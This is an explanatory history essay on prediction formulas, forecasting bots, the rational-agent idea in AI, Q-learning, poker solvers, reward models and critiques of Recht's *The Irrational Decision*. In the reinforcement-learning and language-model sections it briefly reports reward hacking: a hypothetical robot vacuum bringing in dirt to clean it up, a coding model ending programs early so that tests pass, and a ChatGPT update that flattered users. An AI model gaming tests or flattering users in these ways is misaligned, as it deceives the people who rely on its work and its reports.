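Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this week he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will predict that he stays at home, but the table does not take broken legs into account.

Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things, but replied that someone should count how often they are right when they overrule the table. Suppose the table predicts a visit to the cinema in 1,000 cases and is right in 900. A clinician overrules it in 50 of them. If the person stays at home in 40 of those 50 cases, the clinician corrects 40 errors and adds 10, for a total of 930 correct predictions. If the person stays at home in only 20, the total is 890. Overruling the table improves the total only if the clinician is right in more than half of the cases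 where they do it. Meehl ended his book by writing that "always the actuary will have the final word," because a clinician's feeling of certainty does not by itself give anyone a reason to believe the prediction.

This reply is good when there are enough such cases to count. A hospital that keeps records, for example, can learn which doctors' exceptions to trust. The reply is weaker when the events are too rare to count. A broken leg is also an unusually easy exception, because everyone understands why it would keep a professor at home and can predict that without many past cases.

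A different objection, from Recht, is that a patient or prisoner may care more about their own case than about the average. A judge may consider benefits that nobody recorded, such as keeping a family together. But a person who wants the best chance of a correct diagnosis still has reason to prefer the method that is right more often. The objection is therefore strongest when the score leaves out something that matters, and weaker when the only question is whether the patient is ill.

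### What experts can add

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn Meehl's suggestion into a method. They divide patients into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully predict who has the disease, then check whether a doctor's opinion is related to the outcome within each group. If it is, the doctor knows something that those algorithms do not capture.

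Suppose an algorithm cannot distinguish between 100 patients, 50 of whom are ill. Its best forecast is a 50 per cent chance of illness for each, which gives an average Brier penalty of 0.25. A doctor then examines the patients and picks out 50 as ill, 35 of whom are. Given the doctor's picks, the algorithm can forecast 70 per cent for those 50 patients and 30 per cent for the others, which reduces the penalty to 0.21. If only 25 of the doctor's 50 picks were ill, the doctor's opinion would add nothing, and the forecasts would stay at 50 per cent.

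In tests on chest X-rays, Alur and colleagues found that human readers did not beat the algorithms on average, but could improve the predictions for nearly 30 per cent of patients. Their method identifies these patients before anyone knows the outcome. These results are more favourable to experts than the older comparisons were. They also fit Recht's argument, because the doctor's opinion becomes another input and the computer still calculates how much weight to give it.

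The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades studying errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Experienced nurses, for example, can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before blood tests detect it, because such babies show real signs of infection and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel just as sure when they have learned nothing.

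The Illinois psychiatrists met neither condition well. The files contained mostly weak cues, the results took months or years to arrive, and nobody learned how the men kept in prison would have behaved. Kahneman and Klein thought formulas had an advantage in such settings because formulas can detect weak cues and apply them consistently. Their conditions help a hospital decide whose judgement is worth testing, but they cannot replace the test, because someone still has to find out whether the cues are reliable.

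Recht warns that practitioners who defer to software may lose their expertise, and that too many automated prompts may tire them or make them careless. A doctor who always sees the computer's answer first gets less practice at forming an independent one. Combining the two answers would then stop working, even though the algorithm had not changed.

### Forecasters and machines in 2026

Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions. In his day, someone had to turn the facts into numbers before a formula could use them. Language models can read ordinary text, so they can now compete on questions about politics and business. In forecasting contests, people and AI programs (bots) give probabilities for events with a clear outcome and a deadline. The organisers then score average performance, as Recht's argument assumes.

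Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Their lead fell to 0.26 that summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time, so the summer result gives no reason to think the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

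The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compares AI systems with people who have excellent forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now considers them close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but his new view is consistent with the scores.

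The ten best bots were drawn from 274, and a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals. If the organisers chose the ten by their results on the same summer's questions, some may have been chosen partly through luck, like the best of the thousand coin-tossing rules. Choosing the team on one season's results and scoring it on the next season's questions would remove the advantage that luck gave it.

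## Artificial intelligence adopts the rational agent, from 1988

The founders of artificial intelligence wanted programs that would act, whereas a forecasting program reports a probability and leaves the decision to someone else. Savage had published his theory of rational action in 1954, two years before the field got its name, but most of the founders made little use of it for about thirty years.

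### Logic, rules and a missing prior

Early AI researchers took their standard of good action from logic. In 1958 John McCarthy, who had named the field, proposed that a program should take an action if it could deduce that the action would achieve its goal. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that this standard neglects uncertainty and other goals. Actions in the real world are not guaranteed to succeed, and someone who wants to reach a place also wants to survive the journey.

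Logic was attractive because control theory's tools suited problems with a fixed set of continuous variables, such as a spacecraft's position and speed. Russell and Norvig write in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI began partly as a way to escape these limits and work on language, vision and planning. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes also argued in 1969 that people rarely have the information needed to assign numerical probabilities.

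Medical programs used probability at first, but the general method needed too many numbers. Suppose a program covers ten diseases and 20 symptoms, each present or absent. A patient may have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of diseases, and each combination needs a probability for every pattern of symptoms, which makes over a billion numbers. Early programs assumed that each patient had exactly one disease and that, given the disease, the symptoms were independent, which reduces the total in this example to 209. Critics called the method "Idiot's Bayes", but *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) reports that one such program diagnosed acute abdominal pain correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 80 per cent for physicians.

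Most researchers nevertheless moved to *expert systems*, which stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing bacterial infections, gave each rule a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1 for how much the evidence should change a doctor's belief. MYCIN worked without figures for how common each infection was, which seemed an advantage when nobody had good ones.

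But leaving out the prior means treating all diseases as equally common. Glandular fever and the much rarer Hodgkin's disease can look similar in a biopsy. Suppose glandular fever is 50 times as common, and a patient's biopsy is five times as typical of Hodgkin's as of glandular fever. Glandular fever is still ten times as likely, but a program that uses only the biopsy will rank Hodgkin's first.

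### Pearl's networks and the case of 1988

When Russell arrived at Stanford in 1982, researchers there argued that probability could not work in expert systems. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) replied that the field's many substitutes for probability were unnecessary. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, agreed, but people with this view were still outside the mainstream, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Pearl reasoned that if people can cope with many uncertain facts at once, there must be a simple way for a computer to do it.

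His solution was the *Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The program stores only the probability of each event given its direct causes. With 30 yes-or-no events, each with at most three causes, it needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers instead of more than a billion. Unlike Idiot's Bayes, the network allows several diseases at once and symptoms that depend on each other.

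Henrion and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sneezing, which may come from a cold or an allergy. Suppose a person has an independent 10 per cent chance of each, and sneezes if and only if at least one is present. The chance of sneezing is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent, so a sneeze raises the probability of a cold from 10 per cent to 10/19, or 53 per cent. Then a cat walks in, which raises the chance of an allergy attack to 80 per cent. The chance of sneezing is now 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 82 per cent, so the probability of a cold given the sneeze falls to 10/82, or 12 per cent. A rule that sneezing suggests a cold supports a cold equally with or without the cat, unless someone writes a special rule for cats.

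Horvitz, Breese and Henrion (1988), in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that such networks made it practical to return to decision theory. They also recommended *influence diagrams*, which add decisions and a utility to the network. In one example, a heart patient can have an imaging test before choosing whether to have surgery. The utility depends on years of life, quality of life and cost. The program can use it to work out whether the test is worth having, as the doctor did with Wald's risks.

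Most researchers had avoided decision theory because they thought it impractical rather than wrong, as David Heckerman observed in his thesis, *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*. This helps explain why opinion changed quickly once the networks appeared. In *Heckerthoughts* (2023), he gives most of the credit to conditional independence, the property that lets a network leave out arrows. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in these networks is intractable in general, and Horvitz had already accepted in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* that a complete analysis may be impossible.

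### The textbook definition

In 1995 Russell and Peter Norvig published a textbook that organised the whole field around the rational agent. They defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) defines an ideal rational agent as one that always takes the action it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and any knowledge its designer built in.

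Rationality depends on what an agent can expect to happen, so a rational agent can still be unlucky. A man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend is rational even if a door falls off an airliner and crushes him. He would not be rational if he crossed a busy road without looking, because looking is an action that would have improved his prospects.

Someone outside the agent chooses the performance measure. Russell and Norvig suggest judging a robot vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it picks up in a shift, then warn in a footnote that a clever robot might bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. They prefer to measure how clean the floor is, though this is harder than weighing dirt. Dantzig had the same problem when he used a food's dry weight to measure how filling it was.

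A designer could in principle write down the best action for every possible history. Russell and Norvig estimated that a table of these actions for chess would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. Page (2026) argues in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* that designers of current AI agents cannot list a response to every situation either, and that working out the consequences of every action for an ultimate goal would also be far too demanding. Russell and Norvig acknowledged this difficulty but kept perfect rationality as a starting point for analysis.

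### Russell's reply: choose the best program

Russell thought it was a poor aim for a field that builds machines to pursue a standard no machine could meet. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) note that a chess program might be guaranteed to find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Having the program work out how long to search leads to the regress that had troubled Savage, because working that out takes time too.

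They proposed *bounded optimality*, which judges whole programs instead of single actions. For a machine M and a set of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E)

where l ranges over all the programs that M can run, and V is how well each one performs on average. A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so a best one must exist.

Russell and Subramanian illustrated the idea with a mail-sorting machine that receives a letter every second. A careful program reads 99 per cent of addresses correctly but takes two seconds per letter, so it misses every other letter and sorts only 49.5 per cent correctly. A quick program takes half a second and sorts 90 per cent correctly. The quick program is better for this machine, even though the careful one makes better decisions about the letters it has time to read. On a processor four times as fast, the careful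 program would be better because it could keep up with the mail.

Limits on computation can also change the outcome of a game. In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium for unlimited reasoners is to defect throughout. The game theorist Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that nearly full cooperation can be an equilibrium between machines with limited memory. A machine that cannot count to 100, for example, cannot plan to defect only in the last round. Nash's remark that people would not reason back through all the rounds was therefore about the players' computational limits.

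Bounded optimality ends the regress for the agent, which only runs its program. The designer must instead find the best program, and searching all possible programs is far beyond any computer. Russell and Subramanian could find provably optimal designs only for a simple class of machines. The idea is therefore more useful as a definition of success than as a method. Psychologists have since used it to reinterpret human mistakes. Griffiths, in *Humans*, calls his version resource rationality.

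### Learning Bellman's values from experience

Influence diagrams need someone to supply the probabilities. In *reinforcement learning*, a program estimates the value of its actions by trying them. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number that the designer has arranged for it to get. It tries to maximise the *return*, the total of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

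If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 in the next period is worth 9 now.

Christopher Watkins introduced the best-known method, *Q-learning*, in his 1989 thesis. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. When action a produces reward r and leads to state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available next, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The expression r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the right-hand side of Bellman's equation without the averaging over possible outcomes.

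The factory machine earns 10 in each period, breaks with a 30 per cent chance and costs 12 to repair. In one example, the program's estimates are 40 for repairing a broken machine, 30 for leaving it broken and 50 for running a good one. The program repairs the machine, which does not break again that period, so the reward is 10 − 12 = −2. The value calculated from this result is −2 + 0.9 × 50 = 43. With α = 0.1, the estimate for repairing rises from 40 to 40.3. If the machine had broken again, the calculated value would have been −2 + 0.9 × 40 = 34, and the estimate would have fallen to 39.4.

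The program never uses the 30 per cent figure. But because breakdowns occur in about 30 per cent of its updates, its estimate moves over time towards 55.6, the value that an owner who knew the probability could calculate from Bellman's equation. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning finds the right values if the program keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The program must therefore sometimes choose an action that looks worse, as Thompson's method does when it assigns patients to treatments.

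A table of estimates is still subject to the curse of dimensionality. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM replaced the table with a neural network in a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself and came to play nearly as well as the best players. Watkins and Dayan's guarantee does not cover neural networks in general, and engineers rely on tests instead.

### AIXI, the ideal without the limits

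In 2000 Marcus Hutter took the opposite approach to Russell and asked what an agent should do if it had unlimited computing power but knew nothing about its environment. His answer, *AIXI*, considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. A program ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. AIXI then works backwards from a final date, as Bellman did, to find the action with the highest expected total reward.

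Suppose only two programs fit the observations, one 10 bits long and the other 13. AIXI gives the shorter one 2³ = 8 times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the shorter program is right, button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives nothing. If the longer one is right, A gives nothing and B gives a reward of 10. With one press left, the expected reward is 8/9 for A and 10/9 for B, so AIXI presses B. With more presses left, it would also count the value of learning which program is right.

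No computer can run AIXI. To find which programs fit, it would have to determine whether each one ever produces the next observation or runs for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. Hutter described a version that checks only programs up to a fixed length and running time. With a length limit of 100 bits, it would still have to check about 10³⁰ programs before each action.

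The prior also causes trouble, even with unlimited computing power. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly. For instance, it might begin almost certain that any departure from one pointless routine leads to disaster, and so never gather the evidence that would correct this belief. They also showed that every policy is admissible when the agent must allow for all computable environments, so Wald's weakest test doesn't rule out any policy.

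### Regret and the computation of poker

Game theory produced a more practical success. Von Neumann had proved that good mixed strategies exist, and linear programming could find them for small games. *Regret matching*, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, finds them through repeated play. After each round, the player works out how much more each option would have earned than the one played, and adds this to the option's running total. In the next round, the player chooses each option with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring any totals below zero.

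Here is how Row might begin in the first game of the earlier section on game theory, where the best strategy is to play top with probability 0.4:

| Round | Column plays | Row plays and gets | Other option would have paid | Total regret (top, bottom) | Next chance of top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Top, −1 | 1 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Left | Bottom, −1 | 2 | 3, 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Right | Top, −1 | 1 | 3, 4 | 0.43 |

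Row's chance of playing top keeps changing, but if Column uses the same method, the average of that chance over many rounds approaches 0.4. If neither player could have earned more than an extra 0.01 a round by always playing a single option, Row's average strategy guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.18 a round against any opponent, which is within 0.02 of the game's value.

Poker has too many complete strategies to list. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta published *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which applies the method separately at each decision. Two situations count as the same decision if the player holds the same cards and has seen the same bets. The program weights each regret by the chance that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to that decision if the player tried to reach it. If calling would earn 3 chips more than the current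 strategy at a decision with a 2 per cent chance, the program adds 0.06 to the regret for calling. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping all these regrets small keeps the regret for the whole game small.

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so even this method needs a simplified version of the game. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus solved a version that grouped similar hands and bets, then calculated a more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand during play. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won by about $1.8 million in chips. Every night it added responses to the professionals' bets that had exposed gaps in its strategy.

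Professionals then began to learn from such programs. Suppose the pot is 100 and a player bets another 100, holding either an unbeatable hand or nothing. The opponent risks 100 to win 200, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. An opponent can exploit more frequent bluffing by always calling, and less frequent bluffing by always folding. Solvers calculate such frequencies for thousands of situations, and Programmable Mutter quotes Recht's account of professionals memorising the resulting tables for big tournaments.

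Like Row's mixed strategy, the tables win less than they could against a weak opponent. Their guarantee also fails with more than two players, although Brown and Sandholm's later program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Daphne Koller, who had found ways to make poker easier to compute, eventually left game theory. She told Recht that when she simulated complex systems, treating people's decisions as random got her 90 per cent of the way. Her experience suggests that poker, with its fixed rules and payoffs in chips, was a favourable case for game theory.

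### Training a language model

A language model trained only on Shannon's task of predicting text can continue a question with an answer, more questions or a common mistake, because its training text contains all three. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and further with rewards.

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers fit one to people's choices. Raters see two answers, A and B, and pick the better. A second neural network, the *reward model*, gives each answer a score r, and the developers adjust it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the *Bradley–Terry* formula:

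P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 more than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 88 per cent of the time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, but Zermelo had used the same model in 1929 to rate chess players.

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, as it is for von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility. But their method measures how much a person wants something by the risk they will take to get it, whereas a reward model measures how consistently raters choose it. If every rater finds answer A very slightly better than B, the fitted gap between their scores will be as large as the training procedure allows. A single score also can't represent every disagreement. Suppose three raters rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The reward model fits these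 preferences best by giving all three answers the same score.

The developers then use reinforcement learning to raise the average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal result, each answer's probability is its old probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1, where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, with scores of 0 and 2. With β = 1, the second answer's share rises to 45 per cent. With β = 0.5 it rises to 86 per cent, and with no penalty it would be 100 per cent.

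OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in 2022, with comparisons from about 40 contractors. Raters preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. The penalty matters because the reward model only estimates what people want, and optimising it hard enough will exploit its errors. The choice of feedback also matters. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

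For mathematics and programming, developers can check the answer instead of asking raters. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it did this for its R1 models. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. Training then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

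DeepSeek trained a model with this kind of reward alone, and its accuracy on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 per cent to over 70 per cent. A checkable reward can still be the wrong one. OpenAI researchers training a model to write software rewarded it for passing tests, much as the vacuum cleaner was rewarded for collecting dirt. In March 2025 they reported that the model had found ways to make the tests pass without doing the work, such as ending the program before all the tests had run.

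### Where the single utility dropped out

Most parts of this process have a source in the earlier history, but different people set the measure at each stage.

| Stage | Earlier idea | Who or what sets the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Shannon's guessing game; empirical risk minimisation | The writers of the text |
| Fitting a reward | Zermelo's and Bradley and Terry's paired comparisons | Raters, who may disagree |
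| Raising the reward | Bellman's return, estimated by trial | The developer, who also sets the penalty |
| Checking answers | The hidden answers of a test set | Whoever writes the problems and tests |

Savage's agent ranks all outcomes on a single utility scale. DeepSeek's final R1 training combined checks for mathematics and code with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported in July 2025 that its Kimi K2 also graded its own answers against written criteria when no check was available. Developers decide how much each reward counts and can change the mixture for the next version.

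The reward is also usually no longer used once training ends. A model answering a question produces a probability for each possible next token and typically picks one at random according to those probabilities. It does not have to list acts and states or calculate an expected utility, and its immediate goal comes from the user's request. Experiments are needed to determine whether training nevertheless gives it something like a utility of its own. Russell and Norvig's definition had allowed for such a system. They pointed out that a calculator can find square roots perfectly without containing a description of the standard by which people judge it.

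## Did one tradition lead to today's AI? What historians and critics say

Many of the methods used to train language models came from people who were guessing letters, rating chess players or planning sequences of decisions, few of whom were trying to build a language model. In *The Irrational Decision* (March 2026), Recht argues that such methods still belong to a single outlook, mathematical rationality. Historians who had already written about parts of this history are less sure that it was a single outlook.

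### Recht's four fields

Recht gives optimisation, game theory, randomised experiments and statistical prediction a chapter each. Bultheel says the book also covers the digital computer because it made all four practical on a large scale. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational* describes the process as a messy back-and-forth between a growing range of problems and better algorithms and hardware. The standard of stating one measurable goal and choosing whatever scores best on it suited computers, and it then spread to drug trials, public policy and even advice on how to live. Recht objects to this spread rather than to the methods. According to Hedgecock's *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, he ends the book by saying that we "can't compute our way to utopia".

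The technical part of this case is solid. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, had already argued that machine learning today is surprisingly close to the pattern classification of the 1960s. Rosenblatt's perceptron, for example, is an instance of the stochastic gradient method, which still trains neural networks. The method changes the weights a little at a time, in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on one or a few examples. Suppose an example has the loss

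max(0, −y(w · x))

where w · x is the weighted total and y is the correct answer, +1 or −1. The loss is zero when the total has the right sign. When the sign is wrong, the loss falls fastest if the weights move in the direction yx, and adding yx to the weights is exactly Rosenblatt's rule.

The claim about society is harder to establish because it requires evidence that the people who now set medical or public policy got their standard of rationality from these fields.

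### A rationality that belonged to the Cold War

The closest earlier history is *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (University of Chicago Press, 2013), by the historian Paul Erickson and five colleagues. It describes a formal, mechanical "Cold War rationality", whose supporters assumed that a finite set of rules could capture rationality and that anyone could apply them without judgement. The rules might be strategies in a game, a linear programme or a formula for predicting a patient's illness. Programmable Mutter compares Recht's book to a version of this history with more statistics and operations research and less economics.

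Erickson and colleagues tie the ideas closely to events. One chapter covers the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, which used 14 per cent of the US Air Force's budget and gave its planners a reason to mechanise their work. Two of the planners, Wood and Geisler, reported on the airlift's requirements at the 1949 conference where economists and mathematicians discussed linear programming.

The people in this history did not form a single school of thought. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought that the principles of rational choice could explain everything about nuclear war. The psychologist Charles Osgood doubted that frightened people could reason so smoothly, and proposed that the United States make small concessions and invite the Soviet Union to do the same. They disagreed about what rationality required, but both were trying to work out how to make decisions that would prevent a catastrophe.

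The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, where the group worked, dates this episode from August 1945 to the early 1980s. Its summary and Weintraub give several reasons for the decline:

- From the mid-1970s, better relations between the superpowers made nuclear war seem less imminent.
- Defeat in Vietnam discredited the intellectuals who had promised that their methods would bring victory.
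- The generous funding for research on human behaviour dried up.
- Psychologists, among them Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, found that people's judgements regularly broke the rules.

Researchers from different fields then stopped arguing with one another and went back to their own specialities. Erickson and colleagues write that the ideas and practices "have genealogies; they can and should be traced", but that the debate which once held them together has no such continuity. Linear programming, for example, survived without the debate because airlines and oil refineries had their own uses for it. This account leaves room for Recht's view that an outlook is still spreading, but he needs to show that the outlook survived as well as the tools, and an outlook is harder to trace than an algorithm.

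### How a tidy history goes wrong

Weintraub warns against histories, often written by economists, in which each theory simply grows out of the one before it. Such accounts leave out the institutions, funding and chance meetings that determined which ideas survived. In his other book, on game theory, Erickson describes the field as a collection of metaphors, notations and techniques connected by "accidents of history".

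In biology, for example, John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory in 1973 to explain why animals often avoid fighting to the death. Suppose two animals compete for food worth 2, and an injury loses an animal 4. "Hawks" fight until one is hurt, while "doves" give way to hawks and share with other doves. Two hawks average (2 − 4)/2 = −1 each, two doves get 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. If a share h of the animals are hawks, a hawk averages 2 − 3h and a dove 1 − h. These are equal when half the animals are hawks. With more hawks than that, doves do better and leave more offspring, so the population moves back towards half.

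This balance is a Nash equilibrium, but Maynard Smith did not know Nash's work until Peter Hammerstein, a student of the game theorist Reinhard Selten, pointed out the connection. The animals in the model do not calculate anything. Some economists later borrowed this version of game theory because it let them avoid unrealistic assumptions about how well people reason. A history that went straight from von Neumann to modern economics would omit this step, in which game theory did not rely on a rational agent.

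### The economists left out

In *A Tale of Two Rationalities*, Foka-Kavalieraki (2025) points out that histories of Cold War rationality, including the one by Erickson and colleagues, leave out the Chicago school of economics, whose best-known members were Milton Friedman, George Stigler and Gary Becker. On this account, researchers at Princeton and RAND formed one tradition, which had military funding and treated decision-making as a means of control. The Chicago economists formed another. They had much less money, mostly from private foundations that favoured free markets, and studied the choices people make for themselves. Friedman complained that highly formal theory described "imaginary worlds".

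They also differed over policy. In 1963 the Chicago economist Ronald Coase wrote a report for RAND proposing that the government auction radio frequencies instead of assigning them. RAND suppressed it, and it stayed unpublished for about three decades.

Foka-Kavalieraki goes too far in claiming that the two traditions had no connection. Friedman and Stigler spent part of the war in the Columbia research group where Wald and Savage worked, and Friedman helped bring Wald the problem that led to the sequential test. Savage wrote papers on utility with Friedman and was teaching at Chicago when *The Foundations of Statistics* appeared. Stigler's diet problem became a test for Dantzig's simplex method.

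The omission still matters for Recht's thesis. Becker applied economics to crime, marriage and discrimination by assuming that people choose the available option they most prefer, whether their preferences are selfish or generous. His work helped bring the idea of the rational agent into law and public policy, and it relied on price theory rather than computers.

### Kun's objection

Jeremy Kun, a programmer who writes about applied mathematics, agrees with much of the criticism in Recht's book but calls computing "a sideshow" in it. The book's targets include policies that "nudge" people towards better choices, thresholds for medical screening, and the popular writer Steven Pinker. Kun argues that nearly all the failures it describes could have happened with pencil and paper. The people who once dreamed of a society run by computers did not write these policies, and Kun found no evidence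 in the book of a connection between the two.

One of Kun's examples is the programme that matches American medical graduates with hospitals, which Recht praises as a success of game theory. In one version of the method, called *deferred acceptance*, each graduate applies to a favourite hospital. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. Suppose three hospitals have one place each:

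| Graduate | Order of preference | Hospital | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | City, Hill, Lake | City | Cara, Ann, Ben |
| Ben | City, Hill, Lake | Hill | Ben, Ann, Cara |
| Cara | Hill, City, Lake | Lake | Ann, Ben, Cara |

Ann and Ben apply to City, which keeps Ann. Ben then applies to Hill and displaces Cara, who applies to City and displaces Ann. Hill rejects Ann too, so she goes to Lake. Ann would prefer either of the other hospitals, but each has a graduate it prefers to her, so no graduate and hospital would both gain by leaving their matches for each other.

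According to Kun, the programme did this without computers until 1997, nearly 50 years after it began, in one seven-hour day of hectic phone calls. Kun seems to combine two different markets. In 1997 the economists Alvin Roth and Xiaolin Xing described how clinical psychologists filled their internships by telephone in seven hours on one day a year. Medical graduates had been sending their rankings to a central office since the 1950s, and their programme adopted a new algorithm in 1997. Roth and Xing also found that seven hours was too short for the chain of offers and rejections to finish, and the psychologists soon moved to a computerised match. So the telephone example partly supports Recht.

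But the early history of the medical match supports Kun in another way. The match began in 1952, ten years before David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the theory of deferred acceptance. The organisers had found a workable rule without game theory.

### What can be said in reply

The record contains some of the connections that Kun found missing. Howard Raiffa, who had worked on games, took over Wald's post at Columbia in 1952. *Games and Decisions* (1957), by Raiffa and Duncan Luce, explained game theory to non-mathematicians. The book and Raiffa's later courses for managers at Harvard link Wald's field directly to business.

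Nudge policy has similar origins. Kahneman and Tversky judged people's decisions against Bayes's theorem and expected utility, and called departures from these standards biases. Richard Thaler and other nudge supporters then designed policies to correct or use those biases. Erickson and colleagues therefore place Kahneman and Tversky inside the Cold War debate, although the pair's experiments were evidence against its picture of people. Medical treatment thresholds come from the same kind of table that Wald and Savage used.

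This answers the charge that Recht's targets have nothing to do with these fields, but not Kun's point about computers. A psychologist could check someone's answers against Bayes's theorem by hand. Erickson and colleagues avoid the difficulty because they define Cold War rationality by its rules, whether a machine or a clerk follows them. The nine clerks who solved Stigler's diet problem fit that definition.

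The appeal of such rules also has an older explanation. *The Cult of Optimization*, published in The Ideas Letter, cites the historian Theodore Porter, who argued in 1995 that governments came to rely on numbers to avoid depending on their leaders' personal judgement. Officials had that motive long before computers were on sale. The essay also dates the merger of the engineers' and economists' versions of optimisation to the 1990s, well after the war.

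Back of Mind's *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be* suggests a more modest role for the computer. People with a powerful tool have good reason to reshape their problems to suit it, as chip designers did with standard cells. That would explain how computers could strengthen a habit of mind they did not create.

### Weighing the links

| Fields | People or mathematics in common | Early funders |
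|---|---|---|
| Optimisation and game theory | Duality and the minimax theorem; Dantzig's meeting with von Neumann | US Air Force and Navy |
| Game theory and prediction | Wald's decision theory, which Chow used to read characters | US Navy |
| Optimisation and prediction | Choosing weights that minimise an average loss | US Navy |
| Randomised trials and the other three | Neyman and Pearson's tests, which influenced Wald and Dantzig | Mostly separate |

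Proofs and documented meetings are the best evidence that two fields are connected, and both exist for optimisation and game theory. The evidence linking game theory to statistics is nearly as strong. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) notes that Wald cited von Neumann and Morgenstern when he introduced the minimax idea, and that he was a friend of Morgenstern's.

Shared funders are weaker evidence. The Office of Naval Research supported Bellman, Rosenblatt's perceptron and Albert Tucker's seminar at Princeton, whose members included Nash, Gale and Shapley, but the Navy supported a great deal of American mathematics in those years. The military also paid for Norbert Wiener's wartime work on predicting the paths of aircraft, yet Weintraub observes that the approach Wiener developed, which relied on continual feedback, did not fit well with von Neumann's. Funding mattered most when it brought people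 together, as at Tucker's seminar and the 1949 conference.

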